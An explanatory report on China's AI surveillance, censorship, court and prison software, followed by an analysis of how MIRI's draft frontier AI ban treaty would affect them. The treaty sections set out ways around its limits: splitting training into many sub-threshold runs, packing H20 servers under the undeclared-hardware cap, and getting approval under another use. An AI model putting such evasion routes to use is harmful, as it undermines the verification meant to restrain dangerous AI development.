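# China's AI surveillance and social governance under a worldwide ban on frontier AI

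## How the Chinese state uses AI to police, censor and govern

The Chinese party-state uses artificial intelligence (AI) to police, censor and administer about 1.4 billion people. Police forces use cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and search databases that combine travel, phone and bank records. Internet companies filter what their users post. City governments feed camera footage and sensor readings into control rooms, and courts and prisons use software to assess suspects and inmates. Most of these tools use types of AI that spread in the 2010s, before chatbots.

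A frontier AI ban would be a worldwide agreement to stop developing AI more capable than today's, while leaving some existing AI in use. No such agreement is in force. The most detailed text is a model treaty ("the draft agreement") that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. How much a ban would affect Chinese policing depends on what kind of AI the police use and whether they need to build more of it or only keep running what they have.

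### Narrow systems, language models and training

A narrow system is an AI system for one task, such as matching faces or reading number plates. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose model trained on very large amounts of text, and often images. The same LLM can summarise a case file, answer a question or write computer code. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes a similar distinction between the systems of the 2010s, which sorted data into categories and predicted outcomes, and newer generative models, which also produce text, images and code.

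Developers train both kinds by feeding a program many examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are good enough. Training the largest LLMs takes enormous quantities of specialised chips. Running a finished model on one photograph or question takes far less computing, though the total grows with the number of cameras and users.

Face recognition shows why the difference matters. A trained network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and software compares that list with others in a database. To look for a new person, police add one more list to the database, which requires no further training.

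### Who does what

The Ministry of Public Security is the national police agency. The public security system also includes province-level departments, city-level bureaus and most of the civilian police, according to Haver's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, and outsiders know little about its use of AI. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the ministry because its staff had written fewer than 50 public papers.

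The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet. It enforces the rules on what platforms must remove and, with the market regulator, oversees the committee that writes technical standards for AI providers. The political-legal commissions are Party committees that direct the police, prosecutors and courts. They also commission technology, such as the AI system for criminal cases that the central commission assigned Shanghai to develop in 2017.

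Local governments buy and run most of the equipment, so the cost is hard to work out from the central government's accounts. The national plan for 2025 set aside 1.545 trillion yuan for public security, according to Zhu (2025) in the newspaper *China Youth Daily*. That is about 5 per cent of the general public budget, and more than four-fifths of the amount planned for diplomacy and defence together. Central government spending on public security that year was 243.8 billion yuan, against 1.785 trillion for defence, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The central figures understate public security spending relative to defence because, as ChinaPower's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains, nearly all official defence spending is central, while local governments do most of the spending in most other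 categories.

The central government's share looks like roughly a sixth, but this is inexact because one of those public security figures is actual spending and the other is planned spending. Both figures also include courts, prisons and ordinary police wages, so neither measures surveillance spending alone, and the budget has no line for AI.

The Party treats much of this work as social governance, its term for managing disputes, services and unrest at neighbourhood level and above, so official accounts present control and convenience together. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes patrol robots in the city of Wuxi, an earthquake warning service with more than 400 million users, and fraud models that alert local police to suspicious patterns, such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts. Ji calls AI a main driver of Chinese public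 safety and cites a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025, but one year's fall in recorded crime isn't enough to show that AI caused it.

### Cameras and faces

China has the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, according to the Associated Press report in The Star's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch* (2025), but nobody outside the government has a reliable count. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* gives 700 million, almost one for every two people, and credits the figure to the research firm IHS Markit. It also warns that such totals are very hard to establish. But Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China* reports that IHS Markit projected in 2019 that China would have 540 million by the end of 2021, and treats 626 million as the higher estimate. *Is China's facial recognition data for sale?* (Laszczak,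 2025), a film for the German broadcaster DW, puts the number at "over 700 million".

ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* points out that many well-known estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China include private cameras, which police may have no direct way to view. The evidence supports little more precise than a total of several hundred million, public and private together. Local plans give more reliable figures. In Shishan, officials' own definition of full coverage implied more than 33,000 cameras, or 100 per square kilometre. Chicago, a heavily watched American city, had about 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018.

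In a facial recognition system, software finds each face in the camera's video, turns it into numbers and compares the result with a watchlist. If the similarity passes a set level, the system alerts an officer, who checks the match and sends a patrol. Number-plate cameras work the same way, except that the software reads characters, and police can follow a car from one camera to the next. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2020 account in the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper, in which the system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Because a police newspaper will tend to print successes, the case shows how the process works but not how it usually turns out.

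The security forces' published AI research is consistent with this. Murdick and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted research papers from 2010 to 2019 and sorted the AI papers into broad types. Researchers at the Ministry of Public Security had written 470 papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, compared with 47 on language and 9 on robotics. Another 285 were in a catch-all category of general AI. Police research topics included recognising people by face, fingerprint and gait.

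Computer vision dominates the police papers. When the army and the paramilitary People's Armed Police are included, vision is still the largest named field, but the catch-all category is larger, at 6,661 papers to 5,503. The study dates from March 2021, its data stop before the LLM boom, and it covers only work that the forces chose to make public. It is good evidence of what the police built their systems on, but poor evidence of what they are researching now.

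### A recent case: SmartView in Hong Kong

On 16 November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched on face recognition in SmartView, a camera network they began in 2024. The software also monitors crowds and reads licence plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), a report for the Party newspaper *Global Times*, gives a total of more than 10,000 cameras and a plan for 60,000 by 2028. *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Noovo Info, gives a total of more than 5,000. The network includes cameras that belong to other bodies, so the two outlets might have counted different sets of cameras.

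*香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of local press reports, describes two ways police can use the face matching. In the first, an officer enters a suspect's features and the software searches chosen cameras or hours of past footage. In the second, the software watches live video for one person and raises an alarm when that person appears. Police give the example of a missing elderly resident whose family has supplied a recent photograph. During a trial in October, a person in their eighties walked out of a care home, and officers found them within an hour and a half of the report.

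According to the same digest, a police superintendent told reporters that the force lacks the computing power to run face recognition on every camera, so it moves capacity to particular cameras when it needs them. If so, SmartView is limited by the computing power available to run its model. Adding ordinary hardware would remove that limit, but a more capable model would not unless it also took less computing power to run.

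An officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). The police assured Zhao that they keep footage for no more than 31 days and face data for no more than 180, and that officers review whatever the system flags. They credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 crimes by the end of October, but face recognition was still only being tested then, so ordinary footage must account for nearly all of them.

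### Joining the records

Cameras are more useful to police when they can match a face to a name, and the name to a person's history. Ryan and colleagues write that during the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced and visited even people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. By then, police had phone trackers and biometric databases to use alongside the cameras.

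The first obstacle to joining such records was organisational, not technical. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes police departments in the 1980s and 1990s that treated information as their own property, and threw it away or withheld it to avoid helping rivals. The Golden Shield Project, which began in 2003, set out to link surveillance across the country with personal records. A year later, police chiefs agreed on a plan for intelligence offices to use the results. These offices now exist at the central, provincial, city and county levels, and one Chinese analyst put their staff at 28,000 in 2015. At regular meetings, the staff receive tasks from above and issue targets to the people who collect information. Commanders then use the offices' assessments to decide where to send frontline officers.

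*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), published on a blog by journalists who have worked in China, examines a 2018 police handbook from Tsinghua University. The handbook's screenshots show what officers can see in an application from the Hunan provincial police. When a hotel registers a guest, the police platform receives the check-in in real time. It also receives records of train and air journeys. An officer can open a person's call records, bank records and social media accounts, and receives a warning when someone the system classes as high-risk enters the district. The overview screen counts ex-convicts, drug users and ethnic minorities next to one another. Officers need a login and internal permission to look someone up, but no court order.

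Little of this requires advanced AI. The handbook deals mainly with shared formats, fast searches and a single identifying code for each person, with some basic machine learning to organize the data. The weak point was data entry, which many regional officers had not been trained to do properly. NetAskari thinks the spread of apps and online services has since filled many of the gaps in the data. The handbook is eight years old and partly a statement of ambition, so it shows the intended design but not how well any province has carried it out.

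Other projects linked the records to live video. Murdick and colleagues describe a system that a research centre of the Ministry of Public Security unveiled in 2017 for the airports of Nanjing and Chengdu. It combined camera footage, data from mobile terminals and passengers' social media profiles in one database. Officers could use the database with the video feeds to pick out suspicious passengers or follow a person through the building.

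The best-known platform is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs. It combines data on residents, classes some of them as high-risk and passes their names to the police. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions misidentified people or wrongly classed them as high-risk, and the police had orders to follow the platform without question. An error in the data could therefore lead directly to a police visit or an arrest, whereas officers in Hangzhou and Hong Kong are supposed to check the match. Ryan and colleagues add that the most intrusive methods began in Xinjiang and then spread to regions where the Han majority lives.

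### Neighbourhood grids and City Brains

Much of what the Chinese state knows about its citizens still comes from door-to-door visits under grid management, a system that predates AI and would work without it. A local government divides a neighbourhood into small cells, often of a few hundred households, and assigns each cell a grid worker, who keeps track of who lives there and reports quarrels, hazards and anything that might interest the police. The reports go to the street or township office, which passes them to whichever department has to act. ASIS's *The Rise of the Surveillance State*, an article for the security industry, describes grid management and the Golden Shield as the groundwork for today's surveillance network.

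A "City Brain" does for sensors roughly what the township office does for grid workers. Ryan and colleagues use Chinese procurement papers and press reports to examine the one in Shanghai's Pudong district, which dates from 2018. It tracks 150 "vital signs" of the district, including emergency calls, park visitor numbers and breaches of rubbish rules. Western media reported in 2021 that at least 290,000 cameras were connected to it. The system has three layers, with small platforms for communities and villages at the bottom, township platforms above them, and the district's Brain at the top.

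The town of Zhangjiang shows how the layers connect. In 2023 it ordered an AI platform that would analyse data from 2,300 video sources and a range of other sensors. The technology company Baidu built it. The software had to detect illegally parked vehicles, street vendors in the wrong place and gatherings of people. When it detects a crowd, it raises an alarm, which can be passed up to the district. The order did not specify what sort of crowd should trigger an alarm. Under the order, the platform would also "intelligently enforce the law" in minor cases. This might mean automatic fines, but Ryan and colleagues could not establish what happens in practice.

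The same equipment thus monitors both parking and protests. A Shanghai outlet reported in 2019 that the Pudong Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police, and the system may have grown out of an earlier "Public Security Brain" with over 700,000 sensors and detectors. The welfare and repressive uses of a City Brain differ in the rule for who receives the alarm, but they are hard to separate because both rely on the same cameras and often on the same image-recognition software.

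### Courts and prisons

Once police have a suspect, software helps assess the case. The 206 System, which the central political-legal commission ordered from Shanghai, went into service in 2019. iFlyTek, a company that started in voice recognition, developed it. The system uses data from police, prosecutors and courts to check whether the evidence is in order and whether the suspect meets the conditions for arrest. It then estimates how dangerous the suspect is to society, and prosecutors and judges use that estimate when deciding on arrests and suspended sentences.

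Ryan and colleagues report that two academics gained inside access to the system and to data from 2018 to 2021. The academics found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the alleged crime and the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Defendants learned the final recommendation, but prosecutors did not fully disclose the data behind it, the method or the error rate. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to have a capable AI system by 2025, while insisting that AI would only assist and never decide cases. That assurance protects defendants less where the defence cannot challenge the AI's recommendation.

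Prison surveillance involves fewer steps between detection and response because inmates are already in custody. State media reported in August 2023 that China had more than 100 "smart prisons". Cameras and sensors track inmates' movements, software looks for unusual behaviour, and guards or other staff respond. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a system at Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, that would write a daily report on each prisoner. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou used face recognition for roll call and software to flag inmates who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened.

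### Social credit

China's social credit system is mostly a collection of files and blacklists. Agencies record unpaid taxes, breaches of safety rules and ignored court judgments, and share the lists with one another. Many of the records are about companies. There is no national score for every citizen, although foreign accounts often describe the system as an AI that assigns one.

When a man refuses to pay a debt after losing in court, the court puts his name and identity number on a public list of defaulters. If he then tries to buy a plane ticket, the booking system looks up his number and declines the sale. This requires only a clerk's entry and a database lookup, not a trained model. Some cities have also tried points schemes for residents, but officials write the rules themselves, setting how many points people gain for volunteering or lose for an offence. Police or courts can feed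 such records into a separate AI system, which then does the analysis.

### Filtering what people post

Online censorship relies on AI far more heavily, and private companies do most of it. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users publish, so they censor in-house. The largest, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, also sell their filters to smaller firms. Ryan and colleagues call this a market for censorship, in which the state sets the limits and companies compete to enforce them cheaply.

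When a user uploads a text, picture or video, classifiers estimate the probability that it contains something forbidden. If the probability is above a certain threshold, the platform blocks the post. In doubtful cases the platform may slow the post's spread or queue it for a human reviewer, whose decisions help to refine the classifier. Tencent's system also keeps a risk score for users and penalizes repeated violations more heavily. A few cases reach the police. Baidu reports that it has cooperated with police in more than 100 criminal cases, mainly of fraud and cybercrime, and platforms could use the same channel to pass on political cases.

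Platforms must promote content as well as remove it. Since March 2022, those that recommend content have had to make their algorithms "adhere to mainstream values", which in practice means promoting material the Party approves of. The feed on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, applies both policies in one process, ranking videos by how well they hold attention and demoting or blocking those that break political rules.

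These filters still need many human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that reviewers supply judgement the software lacks. The software fails on satire and coded speech, political sensitivities change faster than its training data, and material in Uyghur or Tibetan often needs a human reader. An LLM's most obvious advantage over a narrow classifier is in this work, and Baidu already advertises LLM review of borderline images.

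## The view that a ban would leave these systems almost untouched

A ban on frontier AI might change very little for the Chinese police. They already have the cameras, databases and filters, and most of these are narrow systems. The draft agreement restricts the training of new and more capable models, so on this view Beijing could sign it and keep nearly everything it now uses to watch and administer the population.

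The argument is an inference from the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They promise to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications", but they don't discuss Chinese policing. They list mass surveillance among the dangers of more advanced AI, but none of the draft's fifteen articles restricts what a police force may do with a face recognition system or language model it already has.

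### The limits in the draft

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform over the whole run. It prohibits any new training run above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the Strict Threshold. For a run between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24, the developer must report it in advance, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers don't have to report runs or get approval for them.

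Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the internal numbers that make up a finished model) of many of them, so anyone can keep a copy. The draft therefore allows people to use these models and aims only to prevent large modifications.

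These ceilings are low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so it could keep V3 but could not train another like it from scratch. MIRI chose conservative limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, as it explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

Article V regulates hardware, which it measures in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres. Any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster and must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Smaller clusters need no declaration, and the owner of a larger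 one may still run existing models on it.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips, ways to manufacture them, and training methods that spread a run across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. Policing is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended. The police research that Murdick and colleagues counted, on recognising people by face, fingerprint and gait, looks application-specific.

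The treaty defines AI broadly enough to include face recognition, since it covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad. In a note to Article II, they write that it should not reach "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems". This note is the best textual evidence for the view, but it is commentary and would not bind anyone. Also, "safe" presumably means unlikely to lead to superintelligence, AI capable of destroying humanity, which is the only sense in which a camera that picks out Uyghur faces is safe.

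### Training a police system

Training a face recognition model takes far less computation than any of the training limits. Most of the figures in the estimate below come from the experiments in *ArcFace* (2018), which introduced a widely used training method. One run used a training set of 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people and took 180,000 steps of 512 images each, or about 92 million image passes. The 100-layer network needs roughly 24 billion operations to process one face, and training triples that because the computer must also work out how to correct the network. Over 92 million passes, the total is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the Monitored Threshold.

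*InterFace* (2022) reports a later run with the same type of network and a version of the same photographs. The run took 295,000 steps, or about 10^19 FLOP, on only two graphics cards. A company that trained on nine times as many image passes as ArcFace would use 6 × 10^19 FLOP, still under 1 per cent of the threshold. Reaching the threshold of 10^22 would take about 140 billion passes, or 100 for every person in China. The figure for operations per image is approximate, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred for the company's run to cross the threshold.

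Language models come closer to the limits. A common estimate of their training FLOP is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers and tokens are the words or pieces of words it reads. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the published figure.

By this rule, a new model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card, could be trained on about 24 trillion tokens before reaching the Strict Threshold, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. But the developer would need American and Chinese approval to use more than about 240 billion tokens, which is very little for a new general-purpose model. A Chinese police supplier could therefore train a small model from scratch without American approval, but probably not a good one.

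Adapting an existing model would be easier. A model with 72 billion parameters could train on another 23 billion tokens without monitoring, enough for more than 11 million case files if each runs to 2,000 tokens. With approval, it could train on up to 230 billion tokens. Adapting a model to one kind of work usually takes far less than either amount.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, so a provincial police department could do the unmonitored retraining in about a week on hardware it would not have to declare. Memory would be tight, because ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.15 terabytes for this model, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes.

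Platforms have to update censorship filters often, and the draft has no rule for adding successive training runs together. Suppose a company retrains a 7-billion-parameter filter every day on a billion tokens of recent posts. Each run takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and is far too small to report, but after eight months the total passes 10^22. The company could apparently continue indefinitely. Negotiators might close this gap, since a developer could use it to make large changes to a powerful model in small steps.

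Even clear limits would be hard to enforce at this scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier work on verification had not assessed how little computing a violation can require before enforcement becomes infeasible. A week's work on two servers is near the bottom of the range the draft tries to cover. If a police department went somewhat over the limit, other governments might never find out.

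### A large model in a police bureau

A city police bureau could also run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 without declaring its hardware. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, each stored in one byte, so it takes up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is slightly too little. Two such servers have enough, and their 16 chips are exactly at the limit for undeclared hardware.

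Chips made for the Chinese market make this easier. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, which at the time restricted computing speed more tightly than memory. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15 per cent of an H100's speed. A server with eight H20s can hold the whole model and counts as 1.2 H100-equivalents, because the draft measures a cluster by its speed alone. A bureau could own thirteen of these servers and stay under the limit.

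One set of eight chips could do a good deal of office work. The model performs about 74 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. At only a tenth of their rated speed, the chips would process about 1,600 tokens a second, or almost 70,000 documents a day at 2,000 tokens per document.

Using newer models would not make these systems much more vulnerable to a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Two H20 servers could hold that, so many bureaus could each run their own copy, provided they did not link their chips to share work or move the chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

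The hardware limit hardly matters for the narrow systems. Sixteen H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could process about 260,000 faces a second. Finding the faces in live video takes additional computing, which the camera can do.

### Street cameras as a computing cluster

Read literally, the draft might cover even a city's smart cameras. Many new cameras contain a small AI chip that detects faces or vehicles before the camera sends the video on. The draft's definition of AI chips includes "NPUs", the usual name for such components, and the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to perform workloads together.

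The draft compares chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value they handle. An H100 scores 15,840, and a camera chip that performs 2 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 16. The limit for a cluster is 253,440, so about 16,000 of these cameras would reach it. The networks planned in Shishan and Hong Kong are both larger than that, although it is unclear from either total how many of the cameras have AI chips.

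Covered clusters must be housed in declared facilities, which is impossible for street cameras. This is a drafting problem that Scher and colleagues didn't intend. They want to exempt image recognition, leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, and expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by features that cameras lack, such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Since a camera chip has about a thousandth of an H100's capacity, negotiators could exempt it by setting a minimum capacity per chip. China would have strong reason to ask for this, as would any other country with smart doorbells.

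### Chips for the next cameras

Chip production is a more serious difficulty for this view, because the draft can halt it. Under Article VI, inspectors must be able to track new AI chips from the factory to the facility where they will run. A factory that does not or cannot have such tracking must stop making AI chips until it does.

Scher and colleagues consider monitoring feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies make most high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. Camera chips come from a wider range of factories, since they don't need the most advanced processes.

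It is unclear whether the rule would apply to camera chips. The draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", whereas a camera chip also compresses video and handles the network connection. The definition also excludes chips made on a process older than 28 nanometres. A broad annex could still include newer camera chips, and China would then have to admit monitors to more factories or stop making those chips. Installed cameras would keep working, but cities would struggle to replace them as they wore out.

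The police also need chips in data centres. The two governments that lead the coalition could cap annual production of AI chips at a level meant to allow replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft does not define an approved application. A cap, together with the restrictions on research into more efficient chips, would make additional computing power scarce. In Hong Kong, where a shortage of computing power already restricts face recognition, that scarcity would matter more than any limit on training.

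### Reading video with a general model

The view that a ban would leave these systems almost untouched is even weaker if police want a general-purpose model to monitor camera footage. A vision-language model can describe an image or answer questions about it, so an officer could ask for "people unrolling a banner" without anyone training a detector for banners. Such a model also needs far more computing power than a narrow system.

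Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters looks at one frame a minute from each camera, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, each frame requires 14 trillion operations, almost 600 times what the face recognition network needs for one face. A million cameras would require about 2.3 × 10^17 operations a second. An H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the system would need nearly 600 of them.

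The same calculation for some of the networks described earlier gives these results:

| Camera network | Cameras | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiang town platform | 2,300 | 1.4 |
| Shishan, planned full coverage | 33,000 | 19 |
| Hong Kong, plan for 2028 | 60,000 | 35 |
| Shanghai's Pudong district | 290,000 | 171 |
| A network of one million | 1,000,000 | 589 |

A town could process one frame a minute from each of its cameras on undeclared hardware. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is enough for about 27,000 cameras at that rate, which is too few for a large district. One frame a minute is also slow for policing, and at one frame a second, even Zhangjiang would need about 80 H100-equivalents.

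Police could still legally run the larger systems in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents moved to a manageable number of sites. Their owners would then use them remotely, much as companies use rented cloud computing today. Governments would have 120 days to move the clusters, although an appendix to the draft allows two years for finding all the smallest covered ones.

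But the operator of a declared facility, unlike that of a police server room, must switch off its chips if the coalition's technical body decides that it cannot verify what they are doing. The draft allows less intrusive verification at sensitive sites, but a police force that depended on a central video model could still lose it if foreign officials lost confidence in the data centre.

### Permission for larger projects

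Police suppliers would need permission only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, but the draft gives them no special claim to it. Article IV(4) lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe, but it does not mention policing. An exception can permit a run above the Strict Threshold.

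The United States could veto an exception for Chinese police. The coalition's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each can block the technical body's decisions. American inspectors can also refuse any run above the Monitored Threshold, and the draft does not require them to give a safety reason. An American government that objected to surveillance in Xinjiang could use this power to obstruct that surveillance. China would have the same power over American projects, so each side would have some reason not to abuse it.

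A supplier might avoid the problem by seeking approval for a different use. Software that detects pedestrians from a moving car can be adapted to detect them from a camera on a lamp post, so an exception for self-driving vehicles could also help the police. An inspector who approved a traffic model would find it hard to know what else it would be used for.

It is also unclear exactly what research would be permitted. A better way to recognise people by their gait is plainly a specific application, but a better way to train models that understand any video is close to general-purpose AI research, even if the police paid for it. The coalition's research division would decide such cases, again subject to either country's veto. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could check compliance with these limits, deliberately takes no position on where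 the boundary should lie.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its training thresholds are the same, but no single country has a veto. A 15-member council decides on exceptions by a two-thirds majority, and a monitored training run can go ahead if the new international agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time. Chinese suppliers would probably find these procedures easier.

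The research rules would be less favorable to these systems. The book's treaty has no exemption for specific applications, and it restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. That rule could apply to a police laboratory that found a more efficient way to run a video model.

### What the advances of 2026 change

The thresholds date from 2025, and developers have since learned to get more from the same amount of training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The high figure matches a December 2025 analysis by MIRI's technical governance team. Negotiators who wanted the same protection today might therefore choose lower limits.

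Face recognition could continue even if negotiators cut the Monitored Threshold by a factor of 60, to about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still more than twenty times what the ArcFace run needed. The cut would restrict language models more. A police department could retrain the 72-billion-parameter model without approval on fewer than 400 million tokens, down from 23 billion. After the agreement took effect, China could veto any permanent tightening, although the director-general could impose an urgent change for 30 days.

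The permission to keep using existing models also depends on how capable they are. Scher and colleagues write that an agreement would have to control use as well as training once running a model could cause a catastrophe. They say the same of AI that can substantially automate AI research, because it could discover more efficient methods that make up for the limits on hardware. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to need such controls.

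A year later, Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, still assumed that people could keep using existing systems because they were not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption now looks doubtful for the strongest models, because AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. There is no agreed test for "substantially automate", so a government could argue that the condition has not yet been met. But the promise to leave current AI in use was based on the models of 2025, and it doesn't automatically apply to those of late 2026.

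If governments did control use, the police might still keep their language models. Barnett writes that inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Summarising case files is not prohibited work, and a small or older model might well be approved.

The larger change would be to hardware. Governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters that could run a dangerous model, so the exemption for 16 H100-equivalents would end. Barnett thinks that containing dangerous models this way might be prohibitively difficult. If governments tried, they would regulate police servers based on what the servers could run, regardless of what they were running. The rule would not cover street cameras, because their chips cannot hold a large model, but it would cover many of the servers that match faces.

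## The view that a ban would take away what the security services want next

A ban could deny the Chinese police tools they expect to have later, even if it let them keep everything they have now. The security services are adding language models to their cameras, databases and filters, and they hope to automate work that now takes large numbers of officers, prosecutors and censors. On this view, a freeze would limit them to models no better than today's, and Beijing would count the lost improvement as a drawback of signing.

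The argument is inferred from what Chinese agencies are buying, announcing and planning. Its weakest step is the assumption that agencies that want more AI also want better AI. A police force that puts an existing model in every station uses far more AI than before, and the draft agreement would allow most of that use. The strength of the argument therefore depends on which tools the services want that today's models cannot provide.

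### Why the leadership wants more AI

Chinese security officials call the change intelligentization, which Rinaldi and Mei (2026) define as the integration of AI into internal security work. Their study for the American research institute RAND, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, examines what the security services mean by intelligentization and which problems they expect it to solve.

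Rinaldi and Mei trace the demand to an organisational problem. Decades of economic and social change have made internal security harder to manage. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, has centralised political authority over it, but the bureaucracy that does the work is still fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei call intelligentization "a workaround, not a restructuring" because AI platforms could give the centre a better view of what happens at lower levels without a reorganisation.

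The problem is much older than LLMs. Police departments were hoarding information in the 1980s, and in 2017, according to Schwarck, the retiring security chief Meng Jianzhu briefed the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, on using AI to predict threats to social order. Earlier police platforms depended on shared formats and careful data entry, but an LLM can find the same person in an interview note, a hotel register and a neighbour's complaint, even if three offices wrote them differently. Even a better model couldn't read a file that another department refuses to hand over.

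Some of the new tools monitor officials as well as the public. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Ryan and colleagues report that a prosecutor who wants to drop a case the system recommends prosecuting must explain why and send an approval form to a superior. The camera maker Tiandy advertises a product for police stations that raises an alert when an officer leaves a detainee alone or questions a suspect without a second officer present. Without such tools, superiors would learn of these things mainly from their subordinates' own reports.

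Rinaldi and Mei warn that the push may create new vulnerabilities while it tries to remove old ones. Cases from elsewhere suggest what some of these might be. Police in Xinjiang who had orders to obey the IJOP platform acted on its errors. Prosecutors who must justify every disagreement with the software have a reason to agree with it, and the centre could mistake their agreement for evidence that the software is accurate. One company, iFlyTek, sells to police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, so a fault in its model could affect every stage of a case. None of these weaknesses arises because the model isn't intelligent enough, although obeying a model that made fewer mistakes would do less harm.

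### The national plan

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told every province and ministry to adopt AI. Its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus, list governance as one of six fields (State Council, 2025). The State Council wants more AI in "public security early warning" and public security management, and a greater ability to use AI to protect national security. It also wants agencies working online to identify information precisely, assess situations before they develop and deal with risks in real time.

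The plan's best-known targets measure the use of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), not policing. Use should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, of a total that the plan leaves unspecified. The State Council counts phones, cars and household robots among the devices, although Ryan and colleagues take the 2027 target to mean that 70 per cent of key economic and governance areas will use such tools. For public governance, the State Council promises only that AI's role will be "significantly enhanced" by 2027, a goal a city could meet with the models it already has.

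The companies that sell to the police have noticed the plan. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that the new political mandate was evident at a security conference held after the plan's release.

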